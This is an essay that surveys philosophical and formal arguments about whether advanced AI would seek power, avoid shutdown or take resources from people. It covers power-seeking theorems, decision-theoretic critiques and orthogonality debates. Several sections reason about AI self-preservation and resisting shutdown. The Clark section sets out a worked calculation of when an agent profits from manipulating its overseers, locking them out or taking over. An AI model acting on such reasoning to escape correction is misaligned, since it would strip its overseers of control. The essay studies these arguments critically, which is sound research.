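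This is a good answer to anyone who thought the results depended on perfect rationality, but it doesn't make power-seeking more likely in a system that someone has trained for a purpose. A taxi is retargetable because it can go to any address in the city. Most addresses aren't the hospital, but a passenger who asks for the hospital will probably get there. The same flexibility that allows many bad settings also allows developers to choose a good one, and we can't tell whether they will succeed by counting settings.

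Turner and Tadepalli accept some of this. For example, they say their results wouldn't be worrying if the AI were aligned with human interests, though they add that nobody yet knows how to align highly intelligent agents.

### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorems in an argument for catastrophe. One is that the theorems are about keeping options open and not being switched off, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about disempowering humanity. An agent can avoid being switched off without harming anyone, just as employees who don't want to lose their jobs usually try to do good work.

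Thorstad thinks the shutdown result belongs later in the argument, as a reply to the suggestion that we could simply turn off an AI that is already trying to disempower people. The theorems are a reason to expect such an AI to resist, but they don't explain why it is trying to disempower people in the first place.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they don't prove it. They write that they don't yet understand formally when agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. Calling what these agents seek "power" doesn't establish the conjecture either, because, as Thorstad points out, an agent could seek power in this sense in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

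*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) comes closer to the right subject because it models taking resources. The model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a stock of resources, which can include technology as well as matter and energy. The agent uses these resources to change the regions and tries to maximize the sum of the scores it gives to each region's final state. Some actions return more resources than they use. Solar panels, for example, take energy to build but eventually produce more than that.

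Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens on Earth, and could score 100 without using anything from Earth or 130 by also using Earth's resources. Suppose too that it can collect those resources through actions that yield at least as many resources as they use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes resources from Earth. They extend the result to an agent that cares a little about Earth. If the state of Earth can change the agent's score by at most 20, every optimal plan still takes resources from Earth, since 130 is more than 100 + 20. If the state of Earth can change the score by 40, the theorem no longer applies.

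Some people have suggested that a powerful AI would leave us alone because space has so much more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that it could take that energy and ours as well, unless collecting ours took more resources than it yielded. Others have suggested that the AI would trade with us. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it would do so only while trade brought in more resources than force.

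Even so, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do something on Earth that produces resources, which could be putting one solar panel on a roof. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy universe made of bits to show how much further an agent might go. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about, and it can burn a bit anywhere to get the energy to change another. If it doesn't care about a region and there are enough bits left to fix elsewhere, it burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If it does care about the region, it turns almost every bit there into a 1 or burns it. So people may suffer even in a region the agent cares about, because it may not want the region to be the way they want it.

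Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, grants that a premise like this might, if true, establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He objects that it wouldn't do so through instrumental convergence, because the premise is about how an agent trades off what it values. That seems right. Everyone can agree that an agent would be dangerous if it cared nothing for people and could easily take their resources. The theorem usefully specifies how little an agent has to care about people to be dangerous, but it doesn't show whether anyone will build such an agent. In Thorstad's terms, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe what happens after rapid swamping, once some other goal outweighs the harm to people.

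### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects that we could easily remove the threat in the theorems. Most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown because shutdown is a single state, so we could replace it with a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. Thorstad calls this network Dreamland, and each state in it stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

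He says only that Dreamland must be large enough. We can see why with a small example. Suppose Dreamland has eight states and there are two rooms outside it. If we shuffle ten different rewards among these ten states, the highest reward is equally likely to land on each. It therefore lands in Dreamland in 8 of every 10 arrangements, and in those a patient agent will go there. The same kind of count that favoured staying on now favours remaining in Dreamland for ever.

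Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case we can deal with dangerous agents by telling them about it. Or they can say, more sensibly, that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same and wouldn't be drawn in by how many there are. But then the number of states shouldn't matter in the original argument either.

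Defenders' best reply is to count kinds of things rather than states. In part of their discussion of Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli attach rewards to kinds of items, such as keys and swords, rather than to individual screens. A trained agent may stay in the first room because the key there has a higher reward than a sword elsewhere. Swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. If we count this way, adding more copies of the same thing makes no difference. Suppose an agent can find coffee, keys and paperclips only outside Dreamland, can count sheep only inside it, and can pursue only one of the four. If we shuffle four different rewards among them, the agent stays outside in 3 of every 4 arrangements, however many states Dreamland has.

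So Dreamland doesn't refute every counting argument. But a defender who replies this way has to say which things an agent's goals could be about. Someone who listed forty harmless pastimes inside Dreamland and three things outside it would get the opposite answer. To choose the right list, we would have to know how training gives an AI its goals, and the theorems were supposed to work without that knowledge.

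### Whose goals get shuffled?

Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who would rob her. That man is possible, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been him. If Thorstad could also blackmail or murder her, and valued those outcomes at −150 and −500, then 18 of the 24 ways of assigning his four values to the four options would make some crime his favourite, but the longer list of crimes wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one.

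Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. In a footnote they say that some shufflings may be more likely than others in practice, and later they acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. That may be true, but it's a claim about how difficult design is, and they don't prove it.

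Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to add training to the model. They start from the fact that many goals can fit the same behaviour in training. One of their examples is an agent trained to play the game CoinRun on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. Its behaviour fit both "get the coin" and "get to the end". When the developers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

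Krakovna and Kramar imagine an agent in a situation entirely unlike its training, where one of its options is to shut down and it can no longer reach any state it met in training. We can therefore shuffle the rewards on the states it can reach without changing anything it did in training, so every shuffled goal still fits its training. If the agent could return to n of these states often enough for the rewards from those visits to add up, then at least n in every n + 1 of the goals that fit its training, leaving ties aside, lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

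Part of the reason is that they give the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Turner and colleagues' model gives the reward for Off at every step, forever. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 10 and a state one step away has a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the stream of 1s is worth 20 when the agent arrives, so the agent stays on. They also don't allow negative rewards, so the agent never shuts down to escape them.

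Their extension answers the complaint that the theorems ignore training. But they assume that the agent is equally likely to have any of the goals that fit its training, which amounts to assuming that training gives no evidence about what the agent will want in a new situation. They call this a simplification and hope that later work will relax it. A dog trained to fetch tennis balls in a garden might chase the wrong ball at the beach, but it probably won't seek out one particular patch of seaweed, even though that goal would also fit everything it did in the garden. Even the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal, ran to the end of the level and not to some arbitrary tile.

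This doesn't settle the matter in Thorstad's favour, because wrong goals can still be dangerous. He assumes that an agent's training will carry over to new situations roughly as its developers want, but in CoinRun it didn't. The dispute is about how trained systems generalise, so we have to study them to resolve it.

Turner's own position moved in this direction. In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli say they are speaking loosely when they treat a reward function as a description of a trained agent's goals. They cite Turner's argument from the same year that capable training methods don't necessarily produce agents best understood as pursuing reward. Reward changes the network during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will try to get reward in new situations. On this view, a theorem about most reward functions doesn't by itself show how most trained agents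 will behave.

Turner and Tadepalli still wrote that sufficiently advanced training would tend to produce agents that seek power over the world. They acknowledge that this rests on speculation that highly capable agents may pursue goals of their own and that different reward settings would give them different goals.

### Which claims the theorems support

The theorems support Goal Realization. In environments with the right structure, keeping options open helps with a wide range of goals, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares show something similar for resources that yield more than an agent uses up collecting them. Tarsney cautions that results depending on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can provide only limited support for convergence in Bostrom's sense. Still, few critics would deny that options and resources are usually useful.

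The theorems support Goal Pursuit only conditionally. If an agent is optimal, or at least retargetable, and every shuffled version of its goal is equally likely, then it will probably avoid shutdown in the environments the theorems cover. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad accepted that some of the theorems establish Goal Pursuit for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, though not for power. His later objection about shuffled goals suggests that this was too generous, because nobody has shown that training makes the shuffled versions even roughly equally likely.

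The theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closest, but their result applies only to an agent that is strong enough to take what it wants and cares too little about people to refrain. The two sides already disagree about whether AI systems will be like that.

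## What does decision theory say when an agent's goals are unknown?

The power-seeking theorems are about agents that collect rewards as they move from state to state. Some philosophers have looked for a more general version of instrumental convergence using decision theory, which studies what it is rational for an agent to choose given its beliefs and desires, whatever those desires are. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) concludes that most of the convergence Bostrom described disappears under this approach. Tarsney thinks more of it survives, though it often doesn't let us predict what an agent will do.

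### Drawing desires at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose goals are unknown. He gives every way the world could turn out, including what Sia does along the way, a randomly drawn score for how much Sia likes it. Each world's score has the same average, is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and is independent of the other worlds' scores.

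Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence has random desires, to see whether convergence follows even then. He thinks it fair to doubt that a superintelligence needs desires at all, and to expect that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something random.

He calls a choice convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia is more likely to make it than the number of options alone would suggest. With four options, that means a chance above 25%. Like Thorstad, he separates what would be useful for Sia to have from what it would rationally pursue. He thinks people blur the two when they say an AI "will be incentivised" to get resources, and calls that a motte-and-bailey.

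Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would pursue resources because it could get them at little cost. He replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence, would face low costs is already assuming something about its desires.

If Sia has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one, however different they are. Given a choice between building a power station and writing a poem, it has a 50% chance of choosing the power station.

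With three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose some than others. Suppose one option leads to a known result, and each of the other two is a coin flip between two results. If the scores for all worlds come from the same bell curve, Sia picks the known result about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32%. Sia values a coin flip at the average of two scores, and averages are less often extreme than single scores. The known result is therefore more likely than either coin flip to be the best option, and more likely to be the worst.

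Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less to chance. The bias doesn't rule out any option, since he proves that when Sia has three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen. It also doesn't obviously favour the goals on Bostrom's list. Sia can't easily predict what it would choose after becoming much cleverer, so cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance than staying as it is.

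### Keeping desires and keeping options

Gallow does recover one of Bostrom's five goals. Suppose Sia will soon choose between two prizes, a and b. Before that, it can either keep its desires or swap them for new ones that would certainly make it choose a. There are then three possible endings:

- Sia keeps its desires and gets a.
- Sia keeps its desires and gets b.
- Sia changes its desires and gets a.

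If Sia keeps its desires, it can pick whichever of the first two endings it prefers, so it should change them only if it likes the last ending best. If the three scores come from the same distribution, each ending is equally likely to be the favourite, so Sia has a two-in-three chance of keeping its desires. Gallow says only that the chance is above 50%. If keeping its desires left nine endings to choose from instead of two, the chance would be 90%. The calculation assumes that Sia judges its later choice by its current desires, an assumption that Southan, Ward and Semler question.

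The same reasoning implies a bias towards choices that lead to more choices, as in Turner and colleagues' theorems. In one of Gallow's games, Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, Sia waits on the first day 90% of the time.

This doesn't necessarily support self-preservation, even though a dead agent has no more choices. Gallow gives the example of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. He gives no figure, but if Sia can play at most twice and its scores for the outcomes all come from the same bell curve, it plays the first round about 64% of the time.

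This sounds absurd because Sia isn't like us. Gallow's method treats death as just another outcome, which Sia is as likely to love as to hate. It also treats surviving a round of Russian roulette as a different outcome from never having played, so Sia may want one and not the other.

### How much of the danger is left?

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. Whether Sia pursues any of them depends on the particular decision, and he doesn't try to say which decisions a superintelligence is likely to face.

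He also doubts that the biases he finds point towards catastrophe. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them depends on how they respond, which is hard to predict. Sia might face more choices once nobody could switch it off, but it might also face fewer, because other people constantly force new decisions on us. People might threaten Sia's desires in some ways and help to satisfy them in others.

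A bias towards an option also doesn't make that option likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that the three biases he identifies at best weakly support Bostrom's claim about catastrophe.

His results are less reassuring if Sia has few options. If it could only disempower humanity or leave it alone, random desires would lead it to disempower humanity half the time. Tarsney similarly says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But a real agent could do millions of other things, and most random desires would favour one of those.

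### Four kinds of power

Tarsney also studies agents with random goals, but he assumes less about how we draw them. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be a favourite, that every pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent cares about something and maximises expected utility. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that how much the agent likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much it likes another.

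Turner's definition of power averages over goals. Tarsney instead looks at the range of prospects an agent can choose from, where a prospect is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. He offers four ways in which one situation can give an agent more power than another.

| Kind of power | X gives more power than Y if | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|---|
| **Inclusion** | X offers every prospect that Y offers, and at least one more. | It is more likely to choose X. |
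| **Interiority** | X extends Y's range in every direction, so the agent could do a little better from X whatever it wanted. | It chooses X with probability 1. |
| **Permuted inclusion** | X would offer everything Y offers and more if we swapped the names of some outcomes. | It is at least as likely to choose X. |
| **Permuted interiority** | X would extend Y's range in every direction if we swapped the names of some outcomes. | It is more likely to choose X. |

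A bus pass that covers all your current routes and some others gives you more power by inclusion. Money might come close to giving you power by interiority, if it improved your chances at whatever you tried. We can also compare situations that have no options in common by swapping the names of the options. By this comparison, being able to visit either of two French towns gives you more power than being able to visit one Spanish town, even though you can't get to Spain.

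Permuted inclusion has only a weak effect because an extra prospect may not make an option any more popular. Suppose one option is a raffle with a 1/2 chance of a car, a 1/3 chance of a boat and a 1/6 chance of a bicycle. The other option lets you choose between two raffles, one with a 1/3 chance of the car and a 1/2 chance of the boat, and one with a 1/6 chance of the car and a 2/3 chance of the boat. Both also have a 1/6 chance of the bicycle. Swapping the car and the boat in the original raffle gives the first of these two, so the second option includes a permuted copy of the original and one more raffle. But with or without that additional raffle, anyone who prefers the car to the boat will pick the first option, and anyone who prefers the boat will pick the second.

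Gallow had already warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends at no cost, then of course it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that his results for inclusion and interiority are elementary but thinks they are worth having, partly because they imply that agents will take risks to gain power. Suppose staying put is worth 0.6 to an agent, a more powerful position is worth 0.9, and a failed attempt to reach it is worth 0. The agent will accept any risk of failure below one third. If staying put is worth 0.95 and the powerful position 0.99, it will accept only risks below about 4%.

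His other reason is that the results cover several of the usual instrumental goals. A living agent can choose to do nothing, so it has all the prospects a dead agent has and usually others too. An agent that gains free information can ignore it, so its range of prospects doesn't shrink. He is less sure about resources, because the claim that they help with every possible end requires quite a bit of idealisation.

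### Ten destinations in a hat

Tarsney admits that real options are rarely related in these ways, because choosing one thing usually means giving up another. He also proves that no definition of power can fix this as long as we know so little about the agent's goals.

Suppose your destination will be drawn from a hat that holds one ticket for each of ten places. You can either remove one ticket or add two more for one of the places. If you remove a ticket, each remaining place has a 1 in 9 chance. If you add two, that place's chance rises to 3 in 12, and each of the others has a 1 in 12 chance.

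Someone who would be happy anywhere except one awful resort should remove that resort from the draw, which guarantees a good holiday. Adding tickets for another destination would leave a 1 in 12 chance of the resort. But someone who only wants to go to Venice should add tickets for Venice, which gives a 25% chance of going there, compared with 11% from removing another destination.

Which option gives you more power depends on what most agents are like. If most are easy to please, most will remove a destination, and if most are hard to please, most will add tickets. Tarsney's conditions allow either, so a ranking can avoid getting some agents' likely choices wrong only by leaving some pairs of situations unranked. To predict more, we have to know something about how the agents got their goals.

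### Does it matter how the agent got there?

Gallow and Tarsney agree that an agent with random goals tends to prefer having more options. They mainly disagree about whether this amounts to a tendency to seek survival and power, and much of that disagreement depends on what counts as an outcome.

Tarsney's argument about survival treats a living agent that does nothing as having the same prospects as a dead one. Gallow counts these as different outcomes because Sia might care whether it is alive, and he thinks any realistic model has to allow for this. An agent that loves calculating pi might not want to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms, even if doing so would let it calculate more digits afterwards.

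If outcomes include everything the agent did, seeking power and not seeking it have no outcomes in common. Neither situation can then offer all the prospects of the other, so inclusion and interiority never apply. Tarsney briefly considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake, and concludes that we could no longer predict any choice with certainty. He suspects agents would still tend to choose power, since we have no reason to think an agent would be more likely to hate seeking power than to love it, but he says the question needs its own paper.

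Tarsney has the better argument about agents that care only about outcomes in the outside world, and people give machines many goals like this. Someone who wants an AI to run a warehouse doesn't usually want it to care whether it is switched on. The roulette result also depends on Sia caring about more than the outcome. If Sia cared only about whether it ended up alive, it would play only if it wanted to die.

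Gallow's argument about prediction is stronger than Tarsney's. Tarsney's strongest results require one situation to offer everything another does, which is almost never true of real choices. Neither Gallow nor Tarsney shows that an agent with random goals would probably disempower anyone.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney finds that his results are more informative in the case of absolute or almost absolute power. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, because it could pick its favourite outcome. An agent with almost absolute power could do nearly as well.

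If future AI agents have a good chance of near-absolute power, most of them will find it tempting unless their prospects are already very good or getting it would require very large sacrifices. But if they live in a world like ours, even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and trying to get more power may mean giving up other things they want, such as a quiet private life. In that case, we can infer relatively little about what they will do from instrumental convergence.

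Seeking this kind of power doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. He expects people to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, but he leaves open exactly when this happens. That is a serious gap in any argument for catastrophe, although humans probably wouldn't give way to an AI that wanted their electricity.

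*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) reaches a related conclusion by distinguishing three other kinds of power. **Resource control** is control over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. **Goal-robust power** is being in a position to achieve your own goal even if things go wrong. **Goal-agnostic power** is being in a position to achieve many of the goals that an observer thinks you might have.

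Levinstein and Rushing expect an advanced AI to seek goal-robust power, because any agent with a distant goal needs plans that still work when something unexpected happens. Of two people taking a bus to the airport, for example, the one with enough money for a taxi if the bus breaks down has more goal-robust power. Control over resources is the dangerous kind of power, but it isn't always the best way to be robust. Many people would avoid becoming president of the United States, although hardly anyone controls more resources. An AI might also need people to do things for it in the physical world, but it might try to take over if it saw them as a real threat to its survival. Levinstein and Rushing personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

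### More likely than what?

Sharadin's question about what it means to "promote" a goal affects an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, the claim that gathering resources promotes almost any goal. A simple answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would. But suppose Artie wants a job at Princeton and will get it only by doing nothing. Doing nothing would promote his goal, but it doesn't fit this definition, because it can't make the job more likely than doing nothing does.

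Sharadin rejects two other baselines and compares each action with a particular alternative. For the coffee robot, that might be asking the human to leave the switch alone. Such arguments then show only that an agent has a reason to do one thing rather than another. For example, almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison. So he has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but that shouldn't worry anyone unless those are his only options.

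Sharadin thinks the case for dangerous AI depends on a similar slip. An agent with almost any goal would do better with extreme amounts of resources than with none, but that is dangerous only if the agent can't choose a moderate amount. A reason to prefer extreme amounts to moderate ones would be dangerous in many situations, but many goals don't give an agent such a reason. For example, someone with a million dollars is no more likely to be able to buy a stick of gum than someone with one dollar.

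Sharadin has a harder time dismissing Bostrom's examples, such as an agent that wants as many decimals of pi as possible and so can always use more computers. He agrees that such an agent would be frightening if seeking extreme resources really did promote its goal, but says nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He also says that pursuing extreme resources is different from having them, because the pursuit is harder and can fail in worse ways. This reply is weaker against a superintelligence, which might find the pursuit easy. And someone who worries about AI doesn't have to show that most possible goals are open-ended if developers are likely to give AI that kind of goal.

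Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal better. If your goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which you have counted 99% of them matches your goal better than one in which you have counted half. Being rich doesn't count any sand, so on this view getting rich doesn't promote the goal. But by the same reasoning, buying a train ticket wouldn't promote the goal of visiting Paris. Defenders of the view usually add that an action can also promote a goal by raising its probability, which brings back the question of what to compare that probability with.

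### Wanting power, but how much?

Like Thorstad, Rory Svarc argues that an agent may want power without wanting it enough to do something terrible for it. He was objecting to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who had doubts about whether people will manage to align extremely powerful AI. States seek power too, but they don't usually obliterate all their rivals, perhaps partly because they care at least a little about the people in rival states.

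Cappelen and colleagues say they are sympathetic to this, but they argue that states deter one another because they can do each other comparable damage, whereas humans might not be able to deter an AI that is vastly more powerful than they are. They are also considering risks over thousands of years, during which even states might cause an extinction-level catastrophe.

They then suggest strengthening the argument by assuming more about the world AIs will live in. People might constantly destroy and replace AIs, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals, which would make a desire for survival or power more likely to end in catastrophe. So they divide the question into three:

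1. How likely is it that the AI will seek power and self-preservation?
2. How likely is it that people will treat it very badly?
3. How likely is a catastrophe if both of these happen?

Multiplying invented answers of 50%, 40% and 10% gives a 2% risk from this route. Cappelen and colleagues don't need much more than that, because they only aim to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. Their argument is a reasonable use of instrumental convergence, but it is much more modest than Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. It also depends on how people treat AIs, which people can change.

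### The price of an off switch

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid relying on random goals. Suppose achieving its goal is worth 100 to an agent, there is a 2% chance that humans will override the agent, and an override would reduce that value by 80 on average. The expected value is then 100 − 0.02 × 80 = 98.4. If humans become less likely to intervene and nothing else changes, the expected value goes up, whatever the goal is.

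The argument covers only goals that take time and can be achieved without human flourishing. The agent must also believe that its overseers would never correct one of its mistakes by overriding it. An agent that expects them to catch its errors might want them to keep the power to override it. Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic" once all its conditions are met, and he acknowledges that people dispute how common such agents will be.

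Clark doesn't draw goals at random, so he thinks Gallow's worries about how to draw them don't affect his argument. But he concedes that knowing only the direction of an effect, and not its size, lets us identify the agent's incentive but not predict what it will do. The agent could accept the risk of being overridden, make itself indispensable, influence people so that they are less likely to intervene, or get rid of them.

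The results of Clark's way of comparing these responses depend heavily on the numbers. In the example above, the agent can gain at most 1.6 points by escaping human control. Suppose a campaign to influence people lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2 points but has a 50% chance of recovering 1 point. If people discover the campaign, they respond with an override that takes 90 points from the agent, 88.4 more than it already expected to lose. With a 1% chance of discovery, the agent would lose about 0.6 points on average by running the campaign, so it should leave people alone. With a 0.1% chance, it would gain about 0.2 points on average.

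Getting rid of everyone would be worse for the agent if it still depended on them. If the electricity, spare parts and maintenance that people supply are worth 5 points to it, even a takeover that was certain to succeed would leave it 3.4 points worse off. Clark warns that this dependence protects humanity as a whole better than it protects the few people who hold the off switch, because the agent could lock them out and lose very little.

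## Is there a useful orthogonality claim between possibility and independence?

Given Clark's and Tarsney's results, we need to know what goals AI systems will have and how firmly they will hold them. The possibility reading is almost no help with this, and few people defend the independence reading. Several writers have therefore proposed claims between these two readings, which Cooper distinguishes in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. Some are about possible designs, some are about what happens to an agent's goals as it gets smarter, and some are about how people build AI.

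### Does an odd goal make an agent more complicated?

Yudkowsky's no-extra-difficulty form of the orthogonality thesis is about agent designs. On this view, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake needn't be more complicated or defective than people whom aliens pay to make paperclips.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky limits the comparison to the problem of changing the outside world. He accepts that it would count against his claim if a paperclip maker had trouble working out how to keep wanting paperclips, or how to build a successor that wanted them, and agents with kind goals did not. He excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some reason other than valuing paperclips.

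The AI researcher Jessica Taylor translates the claim into a statement about the length of computer programs:

length of agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant.

The constant covers the code that connects the two parts. Suppose the shortest program for a brilliant planner takes 1,000,000 bits, a definition of paperclips takes 500, a definition of human welfare takes 50,000, and the connecting code takes 100. A brilliant paperclip maker then takes about 1,000,600 bits and a brilliant benefactor about 1,050,100. Neither needs extra code to stop it from concluding that its goal isn't worth pursuing.

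This doesn't make the two agents equally likely to exist. If we wrote programs by tossing a coin for each bit, any particular program of n bits would have a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so the paperclip maker would turn up 2⁴⁹⁵⁰⁰ times as often as the benefactor. Developers don't write programs this way, and a different method would give different odds. Yudkowsky's claim is about how complicated the agent has to be, but the odds also depend on how people search for it.

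Taylor objects that intelligence and goals can share parts. An agent that has learned to predict people probably already has some concept of human welfare, so its goal might need only a short pointer to that concept. If a pointer to any familiar concept takes 200 bits, the benefactor and the paperclip maker both take about 1,000,300 bits, and the paperclip maker's huge advantage disappears. Goals that fit an agent's existing concepts will take fewer bits than goals that don't, so Taylor concludes that some combinations of intelligence and goals are more natural than others.

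That is a good objection to the formula if we read it as an approximate equation. It's less clear that it refutes Yudkowsky, who denies only that odd goals bring additional difficulty. Some goals could bring less difficulty than the formula predicts without odd goals bringing more.

If Yudkowsky is right, we can't rely on bad goals to make an AI less capable. If wanting paperclips unavoidably made an agent 10% worse at everything, well-meaning AIs of the same size might be able to contain it. Without that handicap, we lose one reason to doubt Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment. But we learn very little about Alignment Difficulty, because a bad goal could be compatible with intelligence and still be easy for developers to avoid. Yudkowsky uses orthogonality to support both the hopeful claim that it is possible to build a nice AI and the worrying claim that if people try and fail, the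 AI won't decide to be nice anyway.

### Values that shift as an agent thinks

Taylor (2024) proposes an alternative, the obliqueness thesis, which holds that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. She rejects both the idea that goals are independent of intelligence and the idea, which she associates with the philosopher Nick Land, that goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She also thinks an agent's mind doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay the same.

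One of her arguments is about limited computing power. Theorists often describe an ideal agent that updates its probabilities perfectly and has consistent preferences. No real agent can meet this ideal in a complicated world, because the calculations are far too long. Limited agents have to take shortcuts, and their preferences may conflict. More intelligent agents are better at finding and removing these conflicts, so their values will tend to change.

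Omohundro's driver, whose preferences send him in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago, is a simple example. Once he notices this, he can fix it by reversing any one of his three preferences, and his choice determines which city becomes his favourite. There are eight ways to prefer one city in each of the three pairs. Two of them go in circles, and the other six are the six possible rankings of the cities. By thinking, the driver can find a reason to change his preferences, but not a reason to favour a particular city.

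A defender of orthogonality can reply that this only rules out inconsistent goals. Wanting as many paperclips as possible is consistent, and so is wanting people to flourish. Taylor agrees that many different goals are consistent, which is one of her reasons for rejecting convergence. But her argument is a problem for the view that a fairly stupid agent already has a precise goal and merely gets better at achieving it.

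Her other main argument concerns an agent's ontology, its picture of what sorts of things exist. An AI might learn what paperclips are from office supplies and later become able to build things atom by atom. It then has to decide whether a microscopic loop of wire counts as a paperclip. A tonne of steel makes a million paperclips if each has to weigh a gram, but a million billion if a billionth of a gram is enough. The AI's original goal may not settle the question, since it never came up before. Two equally intelligent agents that began with the same goal could therefore fill the universe with very different things.

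Researchers have looked for a general way to translate a goal from an old picture of the world into a new one. Taylor isn't convinced a satisfactory method exists. She says she would change her mind about this argument if someone found one.

The difficulty is real, but it may not matter much to us. Humanity would be in trouble whether the agent preferred large paperclips or microscopic ones. An agent could also make only ordinary paperclips, which count on any interpretation, though it would miss a billionfold gain if the tiny ones counted too. Taylor's argument suggests that an agent's goal will change in some respects as it learns, but not that the changes will bring the goal closer to human values.

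Taylor also argues that different combinations of beliefs and values can often explain the same behaviour. Suppose someone carries an umbrella, though she dislikes carrying it by 1 point. She might think there is a 20% chance of rain and dislike getting wet by 10 points, or think there is a 40% chance and dislike it by 5. Either way, she expects to lose 2 points by going without the umbrella, which is worse than the 1 point she loses by carrying it. If we can describe the same difference between people as one of beliefs or one of values, and intelligence affects beliefs, it's hard to be sure that it doesn't affect values too.

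Yudkowsky's own argument relies on such a trade, replacing a belief that aliens will pay for paperclips with a desire for paperclips. Taylor points out that a smarter person would think harder about which paperclips the aliens were likely to pay for. By analogy, a smarter paperclip maker might revise its idea of what it wants. But the umbrella example shows only that an observer can't always separate beliefs from values. A designer who wrote a value into a program could still know which part was which. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about limited computing power.

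People seem to change their values by thinking. Taylor mentions people who come to accept unintuitive ethical conclusions after noticing that their old views treated similar cases differently. This is some evidence that reasoning can change values, though people who spend years on such arguments may have already found them attractive.

The obliqueness thesis has mixed implications for the case for catastrophe. If an AI's values change as it gets smarter, it may lose a good goal as well as a silly one, so developers couldn't simply give a weak system good values and then make it more powerful. A commenter on Taylor's argument pointed out that alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values are like ours, and Taylor doesn't claim otherwise.

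We also can't tell from her thesis how much values will change. Her rough guess is that intelligence and values are about three degrees away from converging completely, but she says it's unclear what question she is answering. Without a way to measure the angle, we can't use the thesis to estimate the risk.

### The price of a replaceable goal

Another argument is about efficiency. Some agents have a model of the world, a measure of success and a planner that searches for actions that score well. Replacing the measure gives such an agent a new goal. Other agents learn habits through model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts their behaviour directly until it earns a lot of reward. These agents may have no separate component that contains their goal.

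One machine-learning researcher argues that habits are much more efficient. The agent does most of its computation during training, so it can act after one quick calculation instead of a long search. It also needn't learn anything irrelevant to its reward. But its habits may be useless if the goal changes. On this view, there is a trade-off between efficiency and the ability to pursue any goal, and no reason to expect developers to choose the most flexible designs.

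A bus driver who has driven the same route for ten years can do it almost without thinking, whereas a courier with a map can go anywhere but has to plan each journey. Giving the bus driver the courier's flexibility would take a lot of effort, but learning a route to a dreadful place needn't take more effort than learning a route to a pleasant one. So the argument shows that making an agent's goals replaceable takes a lot of resources, but not that giving it bad goals does. A developer who trains an agent on a badly chosen reward could get efficient habits that serve the wrong goal.

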